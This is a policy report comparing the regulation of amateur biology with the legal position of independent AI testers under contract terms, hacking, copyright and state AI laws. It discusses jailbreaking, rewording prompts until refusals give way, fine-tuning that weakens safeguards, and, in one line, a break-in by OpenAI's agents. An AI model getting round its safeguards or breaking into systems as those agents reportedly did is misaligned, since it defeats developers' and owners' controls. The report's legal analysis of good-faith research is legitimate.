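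Some European amateurs did not want to leave the matter to the authorities. In December 2017, ukitel and three co-authors, including Trojok, published a retest of three samples that LGL had not examined. EMBL's sequencing centre could revive only one of them. About 83% of the DNA fragments from that sample matched a species of *Enterobacter*, while only 30% matched *E. coli*, some of them probably because the two bacteria are related. The group concluded that the vial most likely held *Enterobacter* rather than the bacteria on the label.

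Other forum members criticized the test. Nathan McCorkle objected to using samples that had been lying around for months. Patrik D'haeseleer suggested that heat during transport might have killed the *E. coli* and left a few hardier contaminants to multiply. Wolfgang Nellen, who was also investigating the kit, answered that at least four independently purchased samples had given the same result. A single spoiled parcel is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this doesn't show where the contamination happened. Nobody could trace a bad batch, because the kits had no batch numbers.

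If every German buyer had obeyed the January warning, none of them would have handled the contaminated bacteria. So the premises rule could have prevented some exposure, but only by accident, because it exists to control genetic modification and the hazard came from ordinary bacteria and poor quality control. Forum members proposed batch numbers, purity certificates and expiry dates, which would have dealt with the problem directly and protected American customers too.

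The episode also damaged trust between amateurs and regulators. According to the retesters, LGL asked the organisers of the Munich event for a vial of bacteria without mentioning that it had already found contamination in another sample. It later declined to share its raw data until it had finished its investigation. Even so, the amateurs consulted the Berlin authorities on how to handle their own samples safely, and a community lab in Switzerland sent its kit to the German authorities for testing. Regulators who want this kind of help from outsiders should probably be more open about what they already know.

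### Rules that follow the money

The United States tied its main rules for genetic engineering to research grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, first issued its guidelines in 1976. Any institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow them for all such research done there, including privately funded projects. The institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside, and it can lose its funding if it breaks the rules.

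Most community labs receive no NIH money, so the guidelines don't bind them. Labs can still follow them voluntarily, and many have set up safety committees like the ones the guidelines require. In most of North America, an amateur can therefore legally do experiments at home that would require a registered facility in Germany. A few places have their own rules, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has regulated this research since 1977 regardless of who funds it.

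Conditions on funding are easy to enforce, because the agency already knows whom it pays and can stop paying. They neither burden nor control amateurs without funding. A charity that supports AI research could use the same method by requiring grant holders to assess an altered model before publishing its weights. The condition would bind the programmer in Case B for as long as his grant lasted, but not the nurse in Case A, who pays for her own subscription.

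### Self-injection and rules for products

American regulators took more interest when biohackers began to experiment on themselves. In October 2017, in front of a conference audience in San Francisco, Zayner injected his forearm with DNA intended to disable a gene that limits muscle growth. The same month Tristan Roberts, a programmer with HIV, injected himself during a live broadcast with an untested gene therapy from the start-up Ascendance Biomedical. Neither experiment had a demonstrated benefit.

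The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in November 2017 with a statement, which Bionity's *Do not try CRISPR at home* reprints. The agency regards any use of CRISPR gene editing in people as gene therapy, so anyone who wants to test it in humans must first apply to the FDA, and anyone who wants to market it needs a licence. The agency also said that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, was illegal.

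The statement was directed at sellers. It announced no action against people who injected themselves, and it did not cover bacterial experiments. It did not deter everyone: in February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. The statement may have discouraged companies from advertising such products, but confirming that would require counting cases before and after it, and self-injections were always too few for a reliable comparison.

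California added a labelling law, Senate Bill 180, in 2019. Since January 2020, it has required anyone selling a gene therapy kit in the state to display a notice, on the website before purchase and on the package, that the kit is not for self-administration. The law does not ban the kits or punish buyers, so amateurs lose nothing, and an honest seller only has to pay for a label. The notice may stop someone who mistakes an educational kit for a medicine, but it will not stop a person like Traywick, who knew what he was doing.

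This exchange is sensible where most of the danger comes from misunderstanding, and so is the warning that the programmer in Case B could put on his download page. But a label is useless against someone looking for a model without safeguards, and might even help that person find one.

### The prosecution of Steve Kurtz

The most damaging response to an amateur biologist was the investigation of Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo. On 11 May 2004 Kurtz called the emergency services after finding that his wife, Hope, had stopped breathing. He belonged to Critical Art Ensemble, a group that made exhibitions about biotechnology, and he kept laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures at home. The police noticed the equipment and cultures and alerted the FBI. Agents detained Kurtz for questioning, sealed off his house, and took his computers, papers and cultures. Hope Kurtz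 had died of heart failure, and health officials found nothing in the house that threatened the public.

The cultures were *Serratia marcescens* and *Bacillus atrophaeus*, two species common in teaching laboratories. Investigators had suspected an offence under biological weapons law, but the June 2004 indictment charged only mail and wire fraud. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered the bacteria, which cost $256, through his university's account with a supplier and passed them to Kurtz, who could not have bought them himself. Prosecutors argued that the two men had defrauded the supplier and the university. The charges carried up to 20 years in prison.

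Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2007 and received a $500 fine. On 21 April 2008 a federal judge, Richard Arcara, dismissed the indictment against Kurtz as insufficient on its face, meaning that the facts the prosecutors alleged, even if true, did not amount to the crime charged. The government did not appeal.

Kurtz had spent nearly four years under investigation or indictment, and there is no sign that the case prevented any harm. The initial police response is easier to defend than the prosecution. The police had good reason to call an expert when they found unfamiliar cultures beside a dead woman. Tests soon removed the reason for alarm, but prosecutors continued, treating a breach of a supplier's customer rules as a federal crime. The FBI later tried outreach to amateur biologists instead.

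The fraud charge matters more to AI researchers than the bacteria do. The security tester in Case C cannot get access without an institution. If a friend at a university lent her an account, the arrangement would closely resemble Ferrell's order for Kurtz. A legislature can prevent similar charges by stating that breaking a supplier's terms is not by itself fraud when the purpose is research and nobody suffers a loss.

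### The American decision to wait

In May 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's institute announced that it had made a bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study synthetic biology, and it published *New Directions* that December. The commission rejected both a moratorium and leaving scientists entirely alone. It called its position "prudent vigilance", and one of its principles was that the state should impose no more oversight than safety, security and fairness require.

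The commission considered amateurs explicitly. It recommended no special restrictions on do-it-yourself biology because synthetic biology's risks, inside and outside institutions, appeared to be under adequate control at the time. But it told the government to keep reassessing the risks in both settings. If a review found a serious danger that nobody was managing, the government should consider compulsory oversight for all researchers, however they were funded. Such oversight would have closed the gap left by the NIH guidelines.

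Environmental and civil-society groups objected that the commission's approach was not precautionary, and more than 50 of them called for a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms. They were mostly concerned about industry. The commission's judgement about amateurs has held up reasonably well, since amateurs went on to found dozens of groups and no disaster followed. Luck and the limits on what a small lab could do may have contributed.

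Delaying regulation is riskier with AI than with amateur biology because the facts change faster. An assessment of amateur biology could remain roughly right for several years, while an assessment of open-weight models may be out of date within months. A government that decides to wait should therefore name a body to review that decision, and require a new review whenever a much more capable model appears. The commission recommended continued review but could not require anyone to do it.

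### Proposals to license amateurs

Some scientists wanted to go further and require licences. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, proposed in 2004 that the authorities license machines that make DNA and track the materials they use. He later argued that everyone who practised synthetic biology, including amateurs, should have a licence, as amateur drivers do. A 2007 study led by Michele Garfinkel of Venter's institute examined requiring owners to register their machines, to get a licence for them, or to get a licence and also show it when buying the necessary chemicals.

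Rob Carlson, a physicist who had set up a laboratory at home, gave the best-known reply. He compared such restrictions with American controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine. In his account, the controls closed many small producers, but large criminal organisations replaced them and were harder to watch. Licensing biology could likewise drive away honest amateurs while those with something to hide worked in secret. The analogy is imperfect because methamphetamine has millions of paying customers and home-made bacteria have almost none, so criminals have less reason to build a hidden supply of bacteria.

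A more practical objection is that licensing harmless work wastes effort. It makes sense to test every driver because any car can kill someone, but most amateur biology uses organisms that pose almost no danger. A licensing authority would spend most of its time examining people who work with organisms such as yeast. It would also have to decide what an amateur should know, and professional biologists would probably write the test around their own training.

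Germany's rule on project leaders is a partial compromise, because one qualified person can cover a whole lab and the other members need no qualification. This favours people who join a group over those who work alone. An AI version might let an experienced researcher vouch for several independent ones, which would help the tester in Case C if the developer accepted the arrangement. A licence would have little effect on work with open-weight models, because only the site hosting the model or a company renting out computers could ask to see it.

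### The tools side by side

Each tool takes effect at a different point, and this largely determines who bears the cost.

| Tool | What triggers it | Burden on an amateur | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered premises (EU, Germany) | Genetic modification, even at the lowest risk level | One notice and continuing records; in Germany also a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer | Notice to an authority before fine-tuning a highly capable model |
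| Funding conditions (NIH Guidelines) | The institution accepts public research money | None without the money | Safety conditions attached to grants or free computing |
| Ban on unapproved sales (FDA) | Someone offers a gene therapy for self-administration | None for work on bacteria; no legal purchase of such products | Ban on selling models modified for a prohibited use |
| Warning label (California) | Someone sells a gene therapy kit | None; the seller adds a notice | Statement of changes and missing safeguards on a model's download page |
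| Criminal prosecution (Kurtz) | Police suspicion, followed by a breach of a supplier's rules | Nearly four years of legal jeopardy | Fraud or hacking charges for breaking a developer's terms |
| Restraint with review (bioethics commission) | Evidence of a serious risk that nobody is managing | None until a review finds such a risk | No new duties, but a fresh review after each major model release |
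| Personal licence (proposed) | Owning equipment, buying materials or doing the work | A test, a fee or both before starting | Licence to rent large amounts of computing or to use a restricted model |

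## Which laws and contract terms already reach an outside AI researcher

An independent AI researcher doesn't have to register with anyone before starting, unlike a German hobbyist with a gene-editing kit. Existing laws still apply, though legislators wrote most of them with hackers, film pirates or very large companies in mind. A developer's contract with its customers restricts testing more than any of these laws do. The table shows where each set of rules affects the three cases.

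| Source of the rule | Case A: nurse probing a chatbot | Case B: programmer fine-tuning an open-weight model | Case C: tester seeking vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's terms or licence | Yes; she can lose her account | The model's licence, plus a closed model's terms if he trains on its outputs | Yes, both before and after admission |
| US hacking law (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Unlikely, unless she returns after a ban | No | Yes, if she borrows someone's account |
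| US law on digital locks (section 1201) | Probably not | Probably not | Only if she breaks the login system itself |
| Law on child abuse imagery | No | Only if he works with such images | Only if she tests for such images |
| State AI statutes | No duties | No duties | No duties, but possibly stricter filters |
| EU AI Act | Probably no duties | Few or none while the work is research | Probably no duties |

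### Terms of service and licences

Everyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts a contract, and the main developers' contracts all restrict testing. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 barred customers from bypassing its safety measures, evading its rate limits (caps on the number of requests in a given time), reverse engineering its models, collecting outputs automatically and using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy that year required the company's prior approval to train another model on Claude's answers or to get harmful outputs by jailbreaking a model (wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards). Google prohibited getting around its safety filters but reserved the right to make exceptions for scientific or educational work. Developers revise these documents often, so anyone drafting a rule around them will need the current text.

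On a literal reading, the nurse in Case A breaks such terms every evening, because she keeps rewording her questions until one gets past the model's refusals. The tester in Case C wants to do much the same thing with permission. If the developer admits her, she may run only the tests listed in the access agreement, and anything beyond it is also a breach.

The programmer in Case B has no account to lose, but he has to obey the model's licence, and licences vary widely. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, while Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids users to remove safety measures intentionally. He probably complies with Meta's policy even if his training weakens those measures, because he doesn't intend to remove them. His training examples could cause more trouble. If he has a strong closed model write them, as researchers often do, that model's terms also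 apply to him. OpenAI's terms would restrict him only if his model competed with OpenAI's, and a model deliberately trained to give bad advice hardly competes with them.

A developer could sue over a breach of its terms, but suspending the account is quicker and needs no court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a review of whether copyright law obstructs research, gives several examples. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, twice banned Reid Southen after he reported that it was plagiarising existing images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added to its terms a threat of legal action against users who try to infringe intellectual property rights. Boucher,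 who researches abuse of online services professionally, described a similar ban in a statement for the same review.

Nobody appears to have counted these bans. The review also lists many studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard whose authors reported no trouble, so a ban is far from certain. But the risk of one may still affect what people choose to study. According to a paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that the office quotes, independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models because a researcher who runs a model at home has no account that a company can close. As a result, the closed products that most people use get less outside scrutiny.

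### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. A company that loses at least $5,000 through such conduct can also sue. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might count as exceeding access, which would have made someone like the nurse a criminal.

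The Supreme Court removed most of that worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court held that this did not break the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. Under the ruling, people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The justices did not decide whether a contract can put something off limits or whether it takes a technical barrier. A federal judge in Washington had reached a similar view in 2020, in a case about researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination by opening fake accounts. The judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the CFAA.

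Ordinary probing from a valid account is therefore very unlikely to be a federal crime. The legal risk rises once a developer has told someone to stop using its service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after a letter ordered it to stop. If the nurse's developer bans her and she opens a new account with another e-mail address, the developer could cite that decision against her.

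Borrowing an account is also risky. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the same court upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a colleague's password to get into their former employer's database. The tester in Case C would be in a weak position if the developer rejected her and she then used a friend's vetted account, even with the friend's consent. Both decisions predate *Van Buren*, but the Supreme Court did not overrule them. Case B falls outside the Act because the programmer works on his own computer with files that anyone may download.

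The Justice Department added a partial protection in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make products or their users safer. But it creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court, as *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out. That paper is from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of people who report security flaws. A later administration can withdraw the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The policy also suits the tester better than the nurse, because dangerous chatbot advice about overdoses isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

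No good-faith AI tester appears to have faced charges under the CFAA. The nearest thing to a threat was OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times* hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI raised this in its defence, not as a CFAA claim, and the U.S. Copyright Office called the accusation vague.

### Copyright law on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in October 2024 it received a petition for one covering AI research. Two groups of supporters explained in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) that they wanted it to cover good-faith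 research into whether AI is trustworthy, as well as research into security and safety. That would include studying whether generative AI produces discriminatory or explicit content, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024).

The office refused, mainly because it concluded that the testers were not breaking section 1201 in the first place. It considered each barrier that they had described:

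- **Accounts.** A login system is a real digital lock, but a person who enters a valid password hasn't bypassed it. This holds even for someone who opens a new account after a ban, and most of the district courts that have considered the question agree. Hacking into the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits.** A rate limit requires users to hold back, whereas a lock requires them to supply something, such as a password. Adding delays between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
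- **Safeguards.** Filters and trained refusals do not control access to a work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. The record also gave no sign that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.
- **Fine-tuning.** A model's earlier safety training is unlikely to count as a lock, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

The office reasoned that an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented any account bans, because the barriers came from the companies' control over their own services. It found no example of a company using the section to threaten someone for testing an AI model. It also thought the researchers would have a good fair-use defence if a company ever made such a claim.

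The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that works on security law, took a hopeful view of the refusal in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. That view is fair, because the refusal gives a defence lawyer an official opinion that common testing methods are lawful under section 1201. But the Copyright Office called parts of the record thin, and a court could disagree with it. The office also warned that its finding about new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". Even where section 1201 permits opening a new account, doing so may still break the developer's terms or, after a ban, the CFAA.

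Recent lawsuits under section 1201 have mostly concerned companies that copy web content in bulk. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's claim against one of them, SerpApi, but left Google free to refile (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*).

The U.S. Copyright Office proposed on 28 October to renew the Section 1201 exemption for good-faith security research, along with every other existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The security research exemption explicitly gives no protection against other laws, including the CFAA.

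The office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, and the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents by 22 February 2027 and those replying by 22 March. Any new petition on AI research should identify a specific project that section 1201 itself prevented, which the last petition did not do.

### Testing for child abuse imagery

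Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case in which American law prevents useful testing. Such images are generally illegal even when an AI model produces them. Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that federal law has no exception for companies or researchers that test whether a model will make them. If the model's safeguards fail, the tester may have created an illegal image.

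Developers can't avoid the problem just by cleaning the training data. One theory is that a model that can draw children and nude adults can also combine the two, so removing either from the training data should help. But in early results from an international team, filters removed about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses, which was a harmless stand-in for sexual images of children. This suggests that somebody has to test the finished model. Staff at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that they would do more of this testing if they knew which parts of it were legal.

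Some states have tried to help researchers. Arkansas's law on possessing this material includes an exception for adversarial testing, but a state cannot exempt anyone from the federal ban. Congress had not settled the matter by August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill to expressly prohibit AI-made child pornography, which had not advanced beyond its introduction.

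Prosecutors do bring cases over AI-made images. In 2024, the Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of them with an open-weight image model. No genuine tester seems to have been prosecuted, but the penalties are so severe that few people would want to risk it.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. Before relying on the provision, a researcher would need to confirm that it is in force and that ministers have designated them. Ministers are unlikely to designate an individual without an institution.

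The three cases as described do not involve this law, because none of the researchers works with such images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher who wants Congress to protect testing, suggested to Mithani that the protection could cover only a company's employees and contractors. Excluding independent researchers is easier to defend for this kind of testing than for other kinds, because an abuser could pose as a researcher.

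### State AI statutes

Four states have passed laws requiring large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the relevant parts of Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 since October 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

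None of these four laws imposes duties on the nurse, the programmer, the tester or any other researcher. disclose.io compared ten state measures, including these four, and found that none creates a new offence, liability or safe harbor for researchers. A developer can also ban a researcher without breaking these laws.

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities from developers' duties when they do academic AI research, but it doesn't exempt independent researchers. This doesn't affect them now, because the law's duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. It could harm them if another legislature copied the wording into a law with a much lower threshold. Copyright law already has an exemption that depends on affiliation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* describes how researchers may bypass digital locks to analyse large collections of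 text, but only if they are affiliated with a non-profit institution of higher education or work under someone who is.

disclose.io suspects that the state laws also affect researchers indirectly, though it labels this an inference. A developer must show how it reduces the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks. It can't easily tell a hired security tester from a criminal, so it has a reason to refuse both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, acknowledged this difficulty in draft guidance in 2025. One of its suggestions was to give "verified organizations" access to such capabilities before everyone else, which would leave the tester in Case C at the back of the queue.

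The argument is plausible, but its last step lacks evidence. Developers were refusing such requests before these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers. The laws also set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far removed from ordinary research. Someone could test the claim by measuring how often leading models refuse authorised security work before and after January 2027, although new model releases would make the comparison difficult.

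Connecticut's wording carries less of this risk because it counts an intrusion as a cyberattack only if the intruder lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Developers therefore don't have to plan for tests that the system's owner has approved. A Michigan bill, still in committee in August, covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, without this distinction. Even Connecticut's definition doesn't require a developer to accept an authorised tester's request.

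### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has exemptions that an individual can use. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption requires affiliation with a university or company. People who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from the Act's duties for users.

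The nurse tests unpaid and in her own time, so she probably falls under the exemption for personal use. The programmer's experiment counts as research as long as he keeps the altered model to himself. His position is less certain if he publishes it, because the exemption requires research to be the model's sole purpose, and anyone could download a public model for another use. However, the Act's rules on supplying models concern commercial activity, which may not include a grant holder giving away weights so that others can check a result. His small training job would also use far less computing power than the threshold at which someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties.

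These exemptions only remove duties under the AI Act. A developer in Europe can still close the nurse's account, and national hacking laws still apply to the tester.

### Federal drafts in the United States

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft on advanced AI from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has sections on audits, whistleblowers and a federal AI centre that would support red teaming with allied countries, but none of its section headings concerns the protection of outside researchers. In July, the two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which turns one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. The bill went to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

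The *FRONTIER Act* would require risk plans and yearly audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years and earned more than $50 million. No independent researcher comes close to those thresholds. The bill would also create licensed verification organisations for the very largest developers. These organisations would have to show the government that they are independent of the industry and submit a detailed plan of their methods. A person working alone could hardly meet those conditions, except perhaps as a subcontractor. disclose.io found nothing in the bill on security research.

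The bill's definition of "deploy" might help outsiders a little, because it would not cover sharing a model with someone mainly for evaluation. A developer could therefore give testers early access without triggering the duties that come with a release, though the bill would not require it to give anyone access.

The bill could also limit what states do for researchers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. A state law that forbade developers to ban good-faith testers might count as such an obligation, at least where the testing concerned dangerous capabilities. A state that narrowed its own hacking law would be less likely to conflict with the bill, because that change would place no obligation on developers.

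## Writing a code of conduct and judging whether it works

A code of conduct can cover behaviour that is legal and that no contract mentions, such as publishing an altered model under a misleading description. It doesn't require legislation, and people may accept it more readily if they wrote it themselves. Amateur biologists wrote two codes in 2011, and the movement's defenders still cite them as evidence that it is responsible. But most of the practical effect came from community labs, which could turn people away.

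### The two codes of 2011

DIYbio.org, the movement's main website, began this work early. According to its *Safety* page, the organisation was founded partly to build frameworks for good practice before amateur biology became widespread. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, joined as a partner, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the work.

The organisation's *Codes* describes the two drafting congresses. In May 2011, amateurs from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, members of six American groups met in San Francisco. BioCurious and BioBridge were local to the Bay Area, while Genspace came from Brooklyn, BOSSLab from Boston, ARC from Houston and LA Biohackers from Los Angeles. So few labs existed then that the delegates probably represented much of the organised movement.

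Each congress produced a list of one-line principles. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven, and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has ten.

| Subject | North American code | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Adopt safe practices | The same |
| Open access | Promote citizen science and decentralised access to biotechnology | The same |
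| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | Share ideas, knowledge, data and results |
| Education | Engage the public about biology and its possibilities | Teach the public about biotechnology's benefits and implications |
| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should" have only peaceful uses | It "must" have only peaceful uses |
| Living things | Respect the environment | Respect humans and all living systems |
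| In one code only | Tinkering, as a source of insight and innovation | Modesty, community, responsibility and accountability |

The four extra European principles are more about the biologist's character than the work. Modesty means knowing that you don't know everything, and community means listening to people's concerns and answering honestly. Responsibility is owed to living systems, because they are complex and change. Accountability covers a person's actions and the code itself. *DIY-Bio* links the differences to the American movement's interest in business and the European movement's interest in community building. That may be right, but seventeen lines of text are weak evidence for a difference between continents.

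Both codes are too vague to settle a real dispute. In June 2013, a group of Californian amateurs raised almost $500,000 from the public for a plant that would glow in the dark, and offered more than 6,000 backers genetically modified seeds to grow at home. An opponent could have cited the American principle of respecting the environment, and a supporter could have cited open access and tinkering. Neither code names anyone to decide between them, and neither includes a complaints procedure or a penalty. The European principle of accountability doesn't specify to whom people are accountable.

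Nobody has formally revised either code since 2011, according to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page, which invites readers to adapt them. A later document, the Community Bio Summit's *Community Ethics*, consists of questions, including how to support openness while keeping its risks in mind. The 2011 codes don't address that problem. They tell people to share, which would be bad advice for someone who has the weights of a dangerous model.

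### How community labs gave the codes force

The Baltimore Under Ground Science Space, or BUGSS, lists the DIYbio code among its safety measures in BUGSS's *Community labs and DIY-Bio*. What governs its members' work from day to day is a much more detailed manual. Burkett and Wonilowicz (2025), in *BUGSS Safety Manual*, set out how it works:

1. **Training comes first.** Members must complete a safety course before they can use the laboratory on their own. People taking a class may work there under an instructor.
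2. **Ordinary work needs no permission.** Members may grow well-known harmless microbes, provided that they can document where they got them, and may generally recombine DNA.
3. **Some work is forbidden.** Nobody may try to create an organism that causes disease in people, use DNA from organisms on the government's list of dangerous agents, or genetically engineer an animal.
4. **Anything unlisted needs written approval.** A member who wants to bring in a new organism or chemical must get the safety officer's agreement beforehand.
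5. **Staff keep track of materials.** Members check organisms and chemicals in and out, and anything in an incubator carries its owner's name and telephone number, its contents and the date.

The manual states that BUGSS does "not want to review each experiment". Reviewing only the exceptions saves the safety officer's time, and iGEM's screening is based on a similar idea. The lab also has its own reasons to enforce the rules, since the manual links tracking materials to keeping the lab's insurance.

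Other labs examine people and projects more closely. At Genspace, directors assess each new member and project, and consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when they lack the expertise, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013). *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that BioCurious requires even experienced scientists to take its safety course, and that its committee can approve, change or reject an experiment that uses an unlisted organism. Labs also borrowed from each other. BUGSS adapted its first manual, from 2012, from the one at BioCurious.

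People without a lab could get advice online. In January 2013 DIYbio.org opened a free service in which volunteer biosafety professionals discussed questions from the public and published their answers. *Ask a Biosafety Expert* lists the Wilson Center and the Sloan Foundation as its funders. The service ran for several years before closing. In the *Ask a Biosafety Expert* closure notice, the advisers explain that some questions were hard to answer because they often knew little about where the person asking worked.

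Later support went mostly to labs. Open Philanthropy's *Genspace — DIYbio Labs Project* (2017) records two grants totalling $706,750 over three years to evaluate and improve safety practices there. BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves* describes a three-day course that BUGSS hosted for community labs in August 2019. Genspace offers a community biosafety handbook on its website. All this took outside money and professional help, and an AI code with neither would probably resemble the 2011 codes without the labs.

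### The FBI's outreach

After the Kurtz case, the FBI tried to get to know amateur biologists before anyone called the police about them. An opening speaker at its 2012 meeting in Walnut Creek, California, said the agency had been in contact with the movement since 2009, according to a transcript on diyhpl.us. The FBI asked amateurs to act as a "first-line defence" and report suspicious behaviour. It also helped Genspace deal with the local fire and health authorities, according to *Becoming biohackers* (2013).

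The FBI agent Edward You explained the reasoning in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has at least one coordinator trained in weapons of mass destruction, whom amateurs can call if something worries them. He compared this to a neighbourhood watch. He reported no identified threats from community labs, but said amateurs had helped the FBI understand where the technology was going. He also suggested that the FBI's contacts had encouraged the movement to write its codes. The dates are consistent with this, though the FBI has an obvious interest in taking some of the credit.

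Critics saw the FBI's friendliness as a way to collect information. In *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, Scroggins describes agents at Walnut Creek testifying that the "new FBI" was different from the old one. In his account, the old agency broke down doors, while the new one gathers and classifies information about possible threats. *Becoming biohackers* reports that an FBI spokeswoman said the agency was not surveilling or investigating any lab.

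The denial and the criticism can both be true, because an agency can learn a lot without opening an investigation if people volunteer information about their colleagues. The arrangement probably helped prevent another Kurtz case, because an agent who knows what a community lab looks like is less likely to be alarmed by one. But amateurs took a risk by talking to an organisation that could also arrest them.

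Canada gave its public health agency the job of keeping in contact with amateur biology groups, and the agency invited them to national meetings in 2016 and 2020. Canadians interviewed for *Make your own laboratory* praised the agency for staying in touch and for not adding rules. The interviewees were well connected, so others may have been less content. Still, a government that wants to hear from independent AI researchers would do better to send technical staff than police officers.

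### What the surveys can and cannot show

Grushkin and his co-authors surveyed DIY biologists for the Wilson Center between January and March 2013, in the first survey of the movement. They received 359 replies, which they estimated came from 8% to 12% of all DIY biologists. Only 8% of those who said where they worked did so exclusively at home. Twelve of 210 people, or about 6%, said they had worked in the previous two years with organisms that needed more than the lowest level of containment. Three quarters opposed additional government oversight at the time, but 43% supported it in the future.

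Grushkin and colleagues concluded that the public's fears had little basis. They conceded that amateurs "lack formalized checks on their work", but argued that most people worked beside others who would notice anything dangerous. Their own survey shows some gaps in this protection. About 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of their experiments from one place to another. Eight of 212 people took their waste to university labs, and the survey could not establish whether they had permission.

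A larger problem is that the team recruited respondents through DIYbio.org, the forums of community labs and hackerspaces (shared workshops for technology projects), and the movement's leaders. A person who avoided all of these was unlikely to see the survey, so the true share who work only at home is probably higher than 8%. The researchers were also close to their subject. A founder of DIYbio.org advised on the questions, and by 2017 Grushkin was running Genspace.

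A later survey has similar limits. *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) is based on 152 usable replies collected between March and November 2021, when DIYbio's online group had more than 5,100 members. Of those who replied, 76% had a natural science degree or were studying for one, and 56% worked or had worked in academia. Many may therefore have learned their safety habits at a university, which would explain careful behaviour at least as well as a code would.

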